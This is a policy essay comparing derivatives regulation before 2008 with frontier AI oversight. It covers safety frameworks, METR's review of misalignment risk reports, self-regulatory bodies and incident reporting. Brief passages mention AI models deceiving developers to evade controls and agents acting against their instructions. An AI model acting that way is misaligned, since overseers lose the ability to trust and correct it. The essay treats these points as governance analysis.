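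In practice, "sophisticated" meant rich or belonging to a listed profession. The CFTC treated a company's assets as a sign of its financial knowledge, and insurance companies of any size qualified. *From bombs to boons* (Lockwood, 2020) describes how a court applied the idea in 1993 to Laszlo Tauber, who had made sixty-eight currency trades with a Salomon Brothers affiliate. He refused to pay his losses, arguing that the trades were illegal because they took place off an exchange. The court found him a sophisticated trader, partly because he kept foreign bank accounts and followed exchange rates on a computer network, so it upheld the contracts.

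By this standard, the claim was largely true in 1999. The Securities Industry Association cited a GAO survey in which only 2 percent of the organizations that used OTC derivatives were dissatisfied with their dealers' sales practices. The GAO had also counted 209 losses that led to complaints about sales practices, of which only 18 involved OTC derivatives, and one dealer was involved in half of those 18. The CFTC's evidence against the claim was that losses had been growing in number and size, even among large users who said they were hedging.

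AIG's customers later showed that they could look after themselves. Goldman Sachs was asking for collateral more than a year before the rescue. But the group had asked only whether swap users needed the protection from dealers that futures law gives customers. It even suggested a stricter test for individuals, possibly requiring them to own $25 million in investments. That would not have helped the public, which had no part in AIG's contracts but took on the risk of rescuing it.

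### Dealers under someone else's supervision

The Working Group's second reason was that federal regulators already supervised most dealers, directly or indirectly. In 1998 the 25 largest derivatives dealers in the world were all banks, securities firms or their affiliates. Bank regulators supervised whole banking groups, but the Working Group admitted that the affiliates in which securities firms kept their swaps were "generally unregulated".

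A voluntary arrangement partly filled this gap. In 1994 Arthur Levitt of the SEC suggested forming the Derivatives Policy Group, which brought together dealers and regulators. Its 1995 *Framework for Voluntary Oversight* set out how securities firms' affiliates should manage risk, report to regulators and deal with customers. According to the Securities Industry Association, these affiliates did about 10 percent of the OTC business, and the GAO estimated that firms following the framework did 90 percent of that. On these figures, securities affiliates with neither a regulator nor a voluntary code did only about 1 percent of the OTC business.

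The SEC relied on consent again in 2004, when it offered to supervise whole investment banking groups. The five largest joined. In May 2008, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, pointed out that no law required such a group to calculate its capital or keep enough cash across all its companies. In September, eleven days after Lehman Brothers, one of the five, filed for bankruptcy, Cox said it was "abundantly clear that voluntary regulation does not work". In *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he explained that the program was weaker because the banks could leave whenever they liked. Supervisors could have made mistakes under a compulsory program too, but they would not have had to worry that a strict demand might end their access to a bank.

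The Working Group also knew about dealers outside both banking and securities regulation. On the last two pages of its report, it wrote that a small number of American dealers belonged to groups such as "insurance companies, finance companies, and energy companies". The group recommended no legislation for them because they had a small share of the market and their trading partners seemed to be keeping the dealers' risks in check, but it thought that "continued monitoring of their activity is appropriate".

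The group explained in a footnote that these firms dealt mainly in derivatives on physical goods, which made up a fraction of a percent of the market. It conceded that the firms' role in energy trading was "quite significant", and the energy company Enron failed two years later. The group was also right about insurers' market share, but it measured that share on one date and across every kind of swap. AIG's subsidiary had written its first credit default swap the year before.

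The recommendation to keep monitoring these dealers had no practical effect, because the group didn't assign anyone to do it or ask the dealers for reports. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which later supervised AIG, was among the agencies that reviewed the report and endorsed its conclusions. A more useful recommendation would have named an agency, required the dealers to report their positions once a year, and set the size above which a position should be reported to Congress.

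### Prices that were hard to move

Futures law exists partly to stop traders from cornering a market. The Working Group argued that this was hardly possible with most swaps, because parties settled them in cash, at a price taken from a separate market with an enormous supply. Nobody could move interest rates, for example, by trading interest-rate swaps. The Securities Industry Association went further and wrote that even the largest central banks acting together found such markets difficult to manipulate.

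The group did not apply this argument to farm products, metals and oil. Its reasoning about trading was sound for financial swaps, but it overlooked the possibility that somebody might falsify the price itself. Many swaps settled against Libor, an interest rate that a panel of banks set by reporting what they would have to pay to borrow. A trader did not need to corner a market, because a colleague could submit a slightly different number. In June 2012 the CFTC fined Barclays $200 million for trying to manipulate Libor and a similar European rate, often to help its own derivatives traders.

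The assumption failed in another way for AIG's swaps on mortgage debt. They depended on the value of securities that hardly traded, so no separate market supplied a price. A regulator could have tested this reason for each new kind of swap by asking where the price came from and who could influence it.

The group had also argued that other markets did not use swap prices to set their own. If trading systems for swaps grew and their prices came into wide use elsewhere, it wrote, "limited regulation" might become necessary. That is a good trigger for reconsidering, but the group did not say who would measure that use. Lockwood notes that by 2004 a CFTC commissioner, Sharon Brown-Hruska, was praising derivatives for improving how markets find prices. If that was true of OTC contracts, the group's condition had begun to be met, but Brown-Hruska was urging caution even about transparency rules.

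### Counterparties who policed one another

The Working Group relied mainly on "private counterparty discipline" to limit the danger to the whole financial system. A dealer that may lose money if its partner fails will check the partner's finances, limit its exposure and ask for collateral. The group judged that both regulated and unregulated dealers did this well. The Securities Industry Association reported that exposures between dealers had stopped rising because firms had reached their own limits and wanted collateral for anything more.

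In a 1993 speech that Lockwood quotes, Mary Schapiro, then an SEC commissioner, accepted that firms could make prudent decisions about their own business but said they had no natural inclination, or responsibility, "to look at the 'big picture.'" Each firm considers whether it will get paid, but it doesn't have to consider what happens if everyone demands payment in the same week.

The buyers of AIG's swaps were a good example of this discipline. Each rating clause made its buyer safer, but together the clauses set off the rush of collateral demands in September 2008. Buyers also could not see one another's contracts, so none of them could judge how much AIG had promised in total. The European banks that bought swaps to lower their capital requirements probably had less reason to examine AIG, since their regulators lowered the requirements whether or not AIG could pay in a crisis.

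Only someone who sees both sides of the market can check counterparty discipline. The GAO's 1994 report, which Lockwood summarizes, found that neither industry nor government comprehensively required dealers to manage their risks well, but it still treated risk management as mainly the industry's job. Federal rescuers later paid AIG's swap buyers for their CDOs and let them keep their collateral, so the buyers who had checked least carefully lost little by it.

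### No compelling evidence

The Working Group found "no compelling evidence of problems" with swaps between two parties that would justify regulating them under the futures law. The Securities Industry Association had similarly argued a year earlier that derivatives users' large losses had not spread to other firms or markets.

Both statements fairly described what had happened, but they were weak evidence about a crisis for the same reason the market's quiet years were.

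Other people had worked out how the harm might happen. In September 1992 the trade magazine *Institutional Investor* described a crisis in which several large dealers built up similar positions and all expected to be able to trade their way out. When they could not, one bank's default would cause losses at many others. An ordinary problem unrelated to derivatives might set it off. The article did not predict AIG, but it described a mechanism that regulators could have looked for before anyone was harmed.

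A regulator who cites a lack of evidence should say what evidence would have appeared by now if the danger were real. Widespread fraud against customers would have produced complaints and lawsuits by 1999, and there were few. The risk that a seller could not pay in a slump would have produced no evidence by then, so the group's finding tells us very little about it.

### From interest rates to mortgage bonds

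These reasons all weakened because people began using swaps for something else. In the first large swap, in 1981, IBM and the World Bank had matching needs and exchanged payments in different currencies. Interest-rate swaps followed. When Congress defined a swap in 1992, it listed twelve kinds of agreement, covering interest rates, currencies and commodities, and added "any other similar agreement". The CFTC copied the list into its exemption. None of the listed agreements paid out when a borrower defaulted.

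In January 1992, when the interest-rate swap market had reached several trillion dollars, Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told bankers that he could not see why so many borrowers would want to exchange one kind of rate for the other. He asked whether some swaps now served purposes at odds with a conservative view of what they were for. "I hope this sounds like a warning," he said, "because it is." Two years later, when he worked for Goldman Sachs, he told Congress that there was "far less risk today than in the past". Dealers had improved their controls by then, which may have justified his change of mind, but the improvements did not resolve his earlier question about what people were using swaps for.

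By 1998 dealers were also trading credit swaps. The Working Group named these in its report but did not analyze them separately. It used an interest-rate swap as its example of a swap that nobody could manipulate.

The use of derivatives changed again after the law passed, when AIG began selling protection on mortgage-backed CDOs. A dealer in interest-rate swaps with customers on both sides can be roughly balanced, because when rates rise, one side of a swap gains what the other loses. But a firm that has sold protection without buying any owes money on most of its contracts at once when house prices fall across a country. Susan Bies, a Federal Reserve governor, said in 2004 that derivatives passed risks to the "parties most willing to accept them", which she saw as a clear benefit for banks, but a party may be the most willing because it has misjudged the risk.

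Regulators could have tied a review to new uses. Suppose the CFTC had promised to reconsider the exemption whenever a kind of contract missing from the 1992 list reached 1 percent of American banks' derivatives. Credit derivatives stood at 0.7 percent in September 1999 and had passed 1 percent by the end of December 2000, the month the Act became law. The threshold is arbitrary, and a review then would have found mostly swaps on company debt. But it would have made regulators go through the five reasons again for a contract that resembled insurance, and at least three of the reasons would have looked doubtful. After the 2000 Act, the CFTC had no exemption to reconsider.

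The Working Group saw that people used derivatives to get around rules, for instance to take positions that a law forbade them to take directly, and it recommended fixing the underlying rule in each case. That advice fits the case of the European banks that later used AIG's swaps to reduce their required capital, since the fault lay in the capital rules. But the advice did not address who would notice the new use in time to fix those rules.

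### Anthropic's safety thresholds

Frontier AI companies have written conditions for themselves. A company's safety framework lists the dangerous abilities it will test its models for and the safeguards it will add when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but each company still writes its own. Unlike the CFTC's conditions, these thresholds call for more precautions when crossed and do not make anybody's contracts illegal, so a company has less to fear from admitting that it has crossed one, though it still has something to fear.

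Anthropic has also begun publishing the reasons for its confidence. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first such document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties the policy might later impose. They judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its wishes to be "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 such a report ran to 186 pages. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post about that report, lists the three dangers the report covers: misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), AI that speeds up AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

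METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has read these documents with more access than the public gets. In early 2026 it reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, including an unredacted one. In October it published a review of the misalignment part of the August report. METR agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training.

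The argument that current models are weak can become outdated. Similarly, the Working Group's remark that insurers had a small share of the market was true when the group wrote it but gave Congress little information about the market five years later. A conclusion that depends on models being weak needs to be tested again with each stronger model, and a company could make this explicit by naming the ability that would overturn it.

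METR also called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result from such methods is about as weak a sign of safety as the absence of swap failures was in 1999. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

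The system works somewhat better with Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research, which applies if a large speed-up is either observed or expected. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in an amended S-1 (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, and said it had not observed such a speed-up from current models. A trigger based on expectations can take effect before the harm occurs, which none of the CFTC's conditions was designed to do.

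The weakness is that Anthropic decides what it expects. In August it estimated that the speed-up was below the threshold, although METR thought the July models might already have crossed it, and Anthropic announced the crossing only in November. Three months is a short delay compared with the years when nobody looked at AIG, but models now improve considerably in that time. METR also works inside Anthropic because the company lets it in, much as the SEC supervised the investment banks because they had volunteered. Anthropic has so far allowed a critic to publish unwelcome findings, but it could change its mind, and other developers could refuse.

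### A self-regulatory body for AI

David Mullins, vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, told swap dealers in 1992 to create a self-regulatory organization "with teeth" or expect something worse from Washington. A voluntary framework followed in 1995 instead. AI companies and the government are now considering the kind of body Mullins described, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organization, supervised by the SEC, that writes rules for American securities brokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them.

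The idea spread quickly. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), Thomas recalls proposing a supervised body of this kind in April. In June, Google adopted the structure in its own plan for federal oversight. By July, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis among the supporters.

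Supporters mainly cite speed and skill. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging the laboratories' precautions, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). The history of derivatives gives this argument some support, since AIG's public supervisor did not understand AIG's business.

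Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, reads financial history with the opposite emphasis. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Steele (2026) accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues that they cannot replace public oversight. The SEC's experience with the investment banks is good evidence for that, since even a public agency had no power to make the banks stay under its supervision.

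An August 2026 article from the libertarian Cato Institute predicts that a single AI regulator modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees U.S. brokers, would not stay private for long. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC in reserve. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun kept behind the door. After this arrangement failed in some respects, Congress gave the SEC power in 1975 to review or change many more of the private bodies' rules and decisions.

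The Constitution also generally bars Congress from giving a private group coercive power without government supervision, and a body that could block the release of a model would have a lot of that power. In a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities, a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The Cato article describes the result as a dilemma, because loose supervision lets a private body exercise public power without accountability, while tight supervision creates the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

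Its solution is to have several private bodies test models, each for one kind of risk and each under an agency that knows the field, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking and the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for all the testing. The private bodies could also write standards and carry out audits, but decisions to compel disclosure, impose penalties or stop a release would stay with a federal agency, or take effect only after a prompt review by one.

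Steele and the Cato article therefore both leave the final decision to the government, but differ over how much private bodies should do first. On testing, the Cato design seems right, because the people who can examine these models are scarce and mostly work outside government. Its plan to divide the work by subject is more worrying, because swaps fell between agencies that each knew their own field, and AIG was able to choose a weak supervisor. The article acknowledges the danger that companies will shop for a lenient evaluator, and relies on the common minimum standard to prevent it.

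The design is least suited to the risks METR reviewed at Anthropic. An AI system that deceives its developers or speeds up the building of its successor falls outside the fields of both the health department and the cybersecurity agency. The Cato article proposes sending questions that do not fit one field to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but mentions only thresholds and minimum standards. Congress would have to require the center or another body to examine a company's models as a whole.

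Which companies a regulator covers matters as much as how it is structured. An earlier proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, noted that every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's xAI already belonged to the industry's joint forum. A regulator built on that forum would initially leave out one large developer. The Working Group thought it could tolerate a few dealers outside the supervised groups because they were small, but AIG became a large dealer outside those groups. A law that covers every developer above a set size, whether or not it has joined an industry body, would avoid the same problem.

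## Reading small failures as warnings

Between 1994 and 2005, several failures and near failures showed regulators how derivatives, and the firms that traded them, behaved under strain. All of them did less damage than people feared. Officials usually attributed each one to a single firm's mistakes, and those explanations were mostly true but incomplete.

### Bankers Trust and its customers, 1994

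American interest rates rose sharply from February 1994, and firms that had bet on lower rates lost heavily, including Gibson Greetings, a greeting card maker in Cincinnati. In 1991 Gibson owed $50 million at a fixed rate of 9.33 percent and bought two ordinary swaps from Bankers Trust, so that part of the debt would follow market rates down. The swaps made money, and Gibson moved on to more unusual contracts, some of which greatly magnified the effect of any change in rates. By late 1993 the notional amount had reached $167.5 million, more than three times the debt. The SEC's *In the Matter of Gibson Greetings, Inc* (1995) records that Gibson never paid cash to get out of a losing contract, but replaced each one with a new contract that included the old loss plus a new profit for the dealer.

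Gibson could not value these contracts itself, so it relied on Bankers Trust, whose staff lied to it. The Fortune article *Untangling the derivatives mess* (Loomis, 1995) quotes a taped call in which a managing director said the bank had told Gibson it was down $8.1 million "when the real number was 14". Gibson's losses had reached $20.7 million when it sued that September. After the bank found the tape, Gibson settled for $6.2 million. Procter & Gamble, which lost $157 million on the bank's contracts, also sued, and settled in 1996.

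Charles Sanford, the bank's chairman, tended to blame the Gibson affair on "two guys". A former managing director told Loomis that the bank had spent years paying and promoting certain kinds of salespeople, who understood what it wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *Procter & Gamble Reaches Accord With Bankers Trust* reports that the bank had settled similar disputes with other large clients, which also counts against Sanford's explanation.

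Regulators fined the bank $10 million, and the Federal Reserve made it give customers regular price quotes for highly leveraged contracts. The salesman paid $100,000 and had to leave the industry for at least five years, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Gary S. Missner* (1996). New accounting rules also required companies to state why they used derivatives.

### The warning about insurers

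GAO published a study of derivatives in May 1994, weeks after Procter & Gamble announced its loss. GAO's head told a House subcommittee that 15 closely linked dealers did much of the country's OTC business (Bowsher 1994, *Financial Derivatives*). He warned that if one of them failed suddenly, the trouble could spread to the others, and taxpayers might have to pay for a bailout. He also pointed out that insurers' derivatives affiliates had no federal oversight, although insurers' derivatives business had doubled between 1990 and 1992. GAO asked Congress to put every major dealer under a federal regulator, starting with the affiliates of securities firms and insurers, which included AIG Financial Products.

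On its page for *Financial Derivatives* (1994), GAO later recorded what happened to each proposal. Congress did not act on the main one. GAO wrote that voluntary measures by six securities dealers, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe", had removed the urgency. None of the six was an insurer. GAO had also asked regulators to keep a central record of the dealers' largest exposures to single counterparties. The regulators answered that they shared information informally when needed and that a central record would cost too much. In a follow-up study, *Financial Derivatives* (1996), GAO still considered many of its concerns valid.

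### Orange County and Barings

Orange County, California, went bankrupt in December 1994 after its treasurer, Robert Citron, lost $1.69 billion of public money. Local governments had given him about $7.6 billion to invest. He borrowed about $12.5 billion more against the fund's securities and put much of the total into notes that paid more when interest rates fell. When rates rose, his lenders asked for more collateral than he had, and some of them sold the collateral they already held.

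Orange County's fund held "almost no derivative contracts", Loomis (1995) found in *The culprits of Orange County*, although headlines blamed derivatives. The fund's notes had derivative-like terms built in, but borrowing caused most of the damage. In *Orange County*, the California State Auditor blamed the treasurer's strategy and asked the state to limit such borrowing to 20 percent of a local fund.

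Several people saw the danger before the bankruptcy. Merrill Lynch, which sold Citron many of the notes, began suggesting in 1992 that he reduce his risks. The county's auditor told officials more than a year before the bankruptcy that nobody was supervising the fund properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Red-Ink Days*. John Moorlach, who ran against Citron in 1994, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that bond brokers he had shown the portfolio to that May were "flipping out". The SEC reviewed the portfolio the same year and found no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC's 1994 Bankruptcy Inquiry Comes Back to Haunt*, but such a review can easily miss a legal strategy that is about to fail.

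The British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in its Singapore office, lost more than £800 million. He could hide the losses because he also ran the office that recorded his trades. Most of the losses came from futures and options traded on exchanges in Singapore and Osaka, so the case is not an argument for moving swaps onto exchanges.

In 1998 Born cited Orange County to senators, along with a GAO count of 360 losses by derivatives users. This was weak evidence for new rules on swaps, since few of the complaints behind that count concerned OTC contracts. But Orange County failed when lenders demanded more collateral all at once, as happened in later disasters in the swap market. A regulator who sorted failures by product might have missed this similarity by treating Orange County as a problem of local government finance.

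### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a private investment fund for rich people and institutions. It looked for similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close. Because the gaps were small, it borrowed heavily to increase its profits. At the end of August 1998 it had more than $125 billion in assets, over 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. At that ratio, a 4 percent fall in the value of the assets would wipe out the capital. The fund also held derivatives with a notional amount of about $1.4 trillion.

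That August Russia stopped paying some of its debts, and investors everywhere rushed into the safest securities. The gaps widened in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion in a month, and by September 21 its counterparties wanted all the collateral they could get. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) judged that LTCM could have defaulted as soon as September 23. That day the New York Fed hosted a meeting of the fund's main counterparties, and fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion of their own money in return for 90 percent of the fund.

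This time the explanation was lax lending. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that the fund's lenders and the firms it traded with had ignored their own standards. Some let it trade without a deposit, and they accepted very little information about its positions. They trusted its partners, who included two Nobel laureates and David Mullins, the former Federal Reserve vice chairman who had told swap dealers in 1992 to regulate themselves.

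Three regulators had each held part of the picture:

- The Federal Reserve had surveyed banks the previous winter. It learned that LTCM was one of the large hedge funds and concluded that the banks were managing such customers well.
- The CFTC had received the fund's annual statement in March, showing leverage of about 28 to 1 and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. Its staff checked the statement for rule violations, along with more than a thousand others, and found none.
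- The SEC heard of trouble in August, but the dealings were in affiliates of securities firms that it had no power to examine.

None of these agencies thought its information important enough to pass on, though they were among those that had told GAO that informal sharing was enough. GAO doubted that sharing alone would have revealed the danger, because the agencies looked at exposures after subtracting collateral, which made LTCM's look small.

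In April 1999 the Working Group, which then included Born, recommended more disclosure by hedge funds, stricter credit checks by those who dealt with them, and power for the SEC and the CFTC to collect information from dealers' affiliates. It did not propose regulating the funds directly, which could "drive them offshore", according to a passage quoted in American Banker's *Clinton Panel*. GAO went further and suggested that Congress consider letting the two agencies regulate the affiliates. The 2000 Act did neither. Congress had already frozen the CFTC's rulemaking on swaps within weeks of the rescue.

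The firms themselves did become more careful. The accountants Arthur Andersen found that every firm they surveyed had less exposure to hedge funds in mid-1999 than before the crisis, though that exposure was already rising slowly again.

### Enron and the unsigned trades

Arthur Andersen also audited Enron, the energy trader, which went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. It also bought derivatives from such entities to protect itself if its investments lost value. But those entities relied on Enron's own shares to pay, so the protection failed when the shares fell. William Powers, who led an inquiry for Enron's board, reported in 2002 that such deals had inflated its earnings by almost $1 billion in little more than a year.

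Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on audits and company accounts. That year, Senator Dianne Feinstein tried and failed to restore federal oversight of private energy trading. The Enron case involved accounting fraud, but it also involved a buyer relying on protection from a seller who would be unable to pay exactly when the claim arose. Regulators could have asked who else was relying on such protection.

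In 2005, credit default swap dealers were agreeing to trades faster than their clerks could get signed confirmations. Hedge funds were also passing contracts to new owners without telling the original counterparty, so a dealer could not always be sure who owed it money. That September, Timothy Geithner, president of the New York Fed, called in fourteen dealers, and they agreed to clear the backlog. GAO reported in 2007 that they had cut the number of confirmations more than 30 days late by 85 percent in about a year.

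Regulators handled the backlog well, treating it as an industry-wide problem and fixing it without a new law. But they were asking whether the paperwork was in order, not how much protection each firm had sold. AIG, which was not one of the fourteen dealers, was still selling protection on mortgage-backed CDOs that autumn.

### Why the failures were reassuring

Officials had good reasons to be reassured. At a Senate hearing in January 1995, regulators said that they needed no new powers and pointed out that no major dealer had got into deep trouble, even in a terrible year for derivatives users. Loomis reports that Senator Paul Sarbanes saw "complacency" in this. The evidence in 1998 was also reassuring. If LTCM had defaulted, individual firms might have lost $300 million to $500 million, but the eight American firms in the rescue each had between $4.7 billion and $42.7 billion of capital.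 When Enron failed, sellers of credit default swaps on its debt paid what they owed. Greenspan said in November 2002 that credit derivatives had helped to spread the losses from Enron and other large defaults.

People also lose money in markets all the time, and a regulator who treated every loss as an alarm would never do anything else.

The record showed that the system could survive the failure of one firm while its creditors were healthy, but not what would happen if the creditors were weak too. In September 2008 the New York Fed again looked to private banks, this time for a loan to AIG, but they would not provide one.

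| Failure | Main explanation at the time | What other firms might share |
|---|---|---|
| Gibson, Procter & Gamble | Dishonest salesmen, careless customers | Buyers who rely on the seller's valuation |
| Orange County | A reckless treasurer | Short-term borrowing to buy long-term investments |
| Barings | A rogue trader | Traders who keep their own records |
| LTCM | Lax lenders | Huge positions with no deposit, hidden from other counterparties |
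| Enron | Accounting fraud | Protection from a seller who cannot pay when it matters |
| Trade backlog | Slow paperwork | Contracts growing faster than anyone can track them |

By 2008 AIG had the problems listed for Orange County, LTCM and Enron. The right-hand column is easy to write with hindsight, though. A regulator in 1999 would have had a longer list, including many items that led nowhere. LTCM also fits the pattern only in part. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets understood that the problem was general, writing that the weaknesses were "not unique to LTCM and its creditors and counterparties", but it still relied mainly on each firm to manage its own risks better.

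### Three questions after a near miss

A regulator can sort the warnings from the ordinary losses by asking:

1. **Do others share the cause?** Describe the failure without naming the firm or the product, then look for everyone who fits the description.
2. **Who else was exposed?** List who would have lost money, and how much, if nobody had stepped in. If nobody can write the list, finding out is the next job.
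3. **Did luck or a safeguard contain it?** A safeguard was in place beforehand, somebody has a duty to maintain it, and it would work again in worse conditions. Anything else is luck.

If no other firm shares the cause of a failure, the firm's own supervisor or the courts can deal with it. If other firms share the cause and a safeguard prevented wider harm, the regulator should find out how large a shock the safeguard could take. If other firms share it and only luck prevented wider harm, the regulator should respond as if that harm had happened. The collapse of Barings called for a modest response. Other banks may also have let traders keep their own records, so bank supervisors needed to check, but the case had no bearing on swaps.

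LTCM was a more worrying warning. By GAO's figures, LTCM and Lehman Brothers both had leverage of 28 to 1, while Merrill Lynch had 30 to 1 and Goldman Sachs 34 to 1. These ratios overstate the similarity, because the SEC considered the securities firms' assets less volatile. But dealers gave permissive credit terms out of habit, and could offer them to any customer with a good enough reputation. Nobody could list who was exposed. LTCM had over 75 counterparties, which did not learn the size of its positions until days before its rescue. By 1998, four large securities firms held 41 percent of their assets outside the units that the SEC regulated.

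Safeguards helped contain the damage. The counterparties held collateral, and the law let them cancel contracts with a bankrupt firm and settle the net amount. But the rescue was luck by this test. Fourteen firms improvised it in about two days, after another group's offer fell through, and it depended on their having cash to spare.

These answers would have justified a search for other large firms that traded without a deposit because counterparties trusted their reputations. A search in 1999 would have found little at AIG, whose CDO swaps came later, so regulators would have had to repeat it every year or two.

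### Collecting AI incidents

All this depends on somebody hearing about the failure. The Gibson tape lay among thousands of recordings for months before Bankers Trust found it.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. Losing control of a model, or having its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) stolen, counts as an incident only if somebody is hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no harm follows, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

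The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but it defines these by the harm they lead to, so near misses don't count. A similar definition would not have covered LTCM, because the fund did not default.

Public databases fill some of the gap. The nonprofit-run AI Incident Database and a monitor at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gather cases mostly from the news. They are good for spotting kinds of harm that recur in public. But their totals also rise when journalists take more interest, and they include a near miss inside a company only if somebody discloses it.

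In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help in a cross-border emergency, but each government can pass on only what its companies have told it.

Incidents in which AI agents act against their instructions are probably the hardest to collect. Developers have seen this in tests and in ordinary use, mostly with little harm. A company can respond by rewriting the agent's instructions or reducing its permissions, and then consider the matter closed. That may be right if the fault lay in the company's own setup, but if it lies in the model, every other customer of that model shares it, and often only the developer can tell which is the case. Reports of harmless cases would let the developer or a regulator see when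 the same fault appears in several places.

### AI-assisted hacking

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The agency found no new methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

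Each victim saw only its own case and would probably blame a missed software update or a weak password. The agency could compare many cases and see that they had a common cause. Any attacker can get the same tools, and any organization with the same weaknesses is exposed, as are the customers whose data it holds. Good security practice is a true safeguard by the test above, but it protects only those who follow it.

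On this evidence, the urgent job is to get more organizations to follow the existing advice. The attacks are a weaker argument for new limits on the models themselves. This judgment depends on attackers continuing to use familiar methods. The agency could make the judgment easier to check by regularly publishing the share of attacks that good practice would have stopped, and by saying how far that share would have to fall before the agency changed its advice.

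## Choosing the first measures

A regulator that has decided to act still has to decide how much to ask of firms. In its 1998 concept release, the CFTC asked about most of the options a financial regulator has short of a ban. The table lists them roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Measure | What it would mean for a dealer | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | Keep written records of trades | Fraud that nobody can prove later |
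| Notice or registration | Tell the regulator it is in business, or pass a fitness check | Dealers the regulator has never heard of |
| Reporting | Send the regulator its positions | Risks that build up unseen |
| Internal controls | Test its pricing models and keep risk staff independent of traders | A firm that misjudges its own risks |
| Sales practices | Explain the risks and give customers regular valuations | Misled customers, as at Gibson Greetings |
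| Eligible parties | Trade only with customers who qualify | Losses for people who cannot judge or bear them |
| Capital | Fund more of the business with its owners' money | A dealer that cannot absorb a loss |
| Clearing | Put a clearing house between itself and its customer | One default that causes others |
| Trading platforms | Quote prices where customers can compare them | Customers who overpay |

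Clearing and platforms come last because Congress later made them compulsory for many swaps. In 1998, allowing them would have relaxed the rules, since the swaps exemption forbade both. The CFTC also suggested milder versions of several measures, such as letting dealers notify the agency instead of registering, or replacing a capital requirement with better disclosure or internal controls. Barbara Holum, one of the four commissioners, still dissented because she thought the release explored kinds of regulation that might not suit a private market.

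The CFTC gave collateral no heading of its own and mentioned it mainly as a tool for clearing houses, although a collateral rule for private contracts would have done more to address the problems at AIG than any measure in the table.

### How long the repair took

In September 2009, G20 leaders agreed that firms should clear all standardized OTC derivatives by the end of 2012 and, where appropriate, trade them on exchanges or electronic platforms. Firms would also report their contracts to central databases and hold more capital against those they did not clear. *Gamblers and Merchants* (Hebert, 2021) describes this as governments taking back authority from a network of private experts.

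Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act the following July. Title VII of the act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps and the SEC authority over swaps tied to a single company or security, and left the agencies to write the detailed rules. According to *Centralized Trading, Transparency and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2018), reporting began in December 2012, compulsory clearing in March 2013 and compulsory platform trading in February 2014.

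Other parts took longer. Murphy (2020), in *Our Lessons Have Returned*, quotes a law firm's count of all the Act's rules, including many on other subjects. By the end of 2015, the deadlines for 271 new rules had passed. Regulators had finished 204 of them and had not yet proposed 33. The SEC's reporting requirement, which covers the kind of swap that AIG sold on mortgage debt, did not begin until November 2021.

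These agencies were acting soon after a disaster and had clear instructions from Congress. An agency that starts before any disaster will probably not move faster, so it has a reason to choose a first measure that is simple to write.

### Reporting and collateral

After 2010, firms had to report the price, notional amount and both parties' names for each trade to a database company. A regulator can add up these records to see how much one seller has promised to all its customers.

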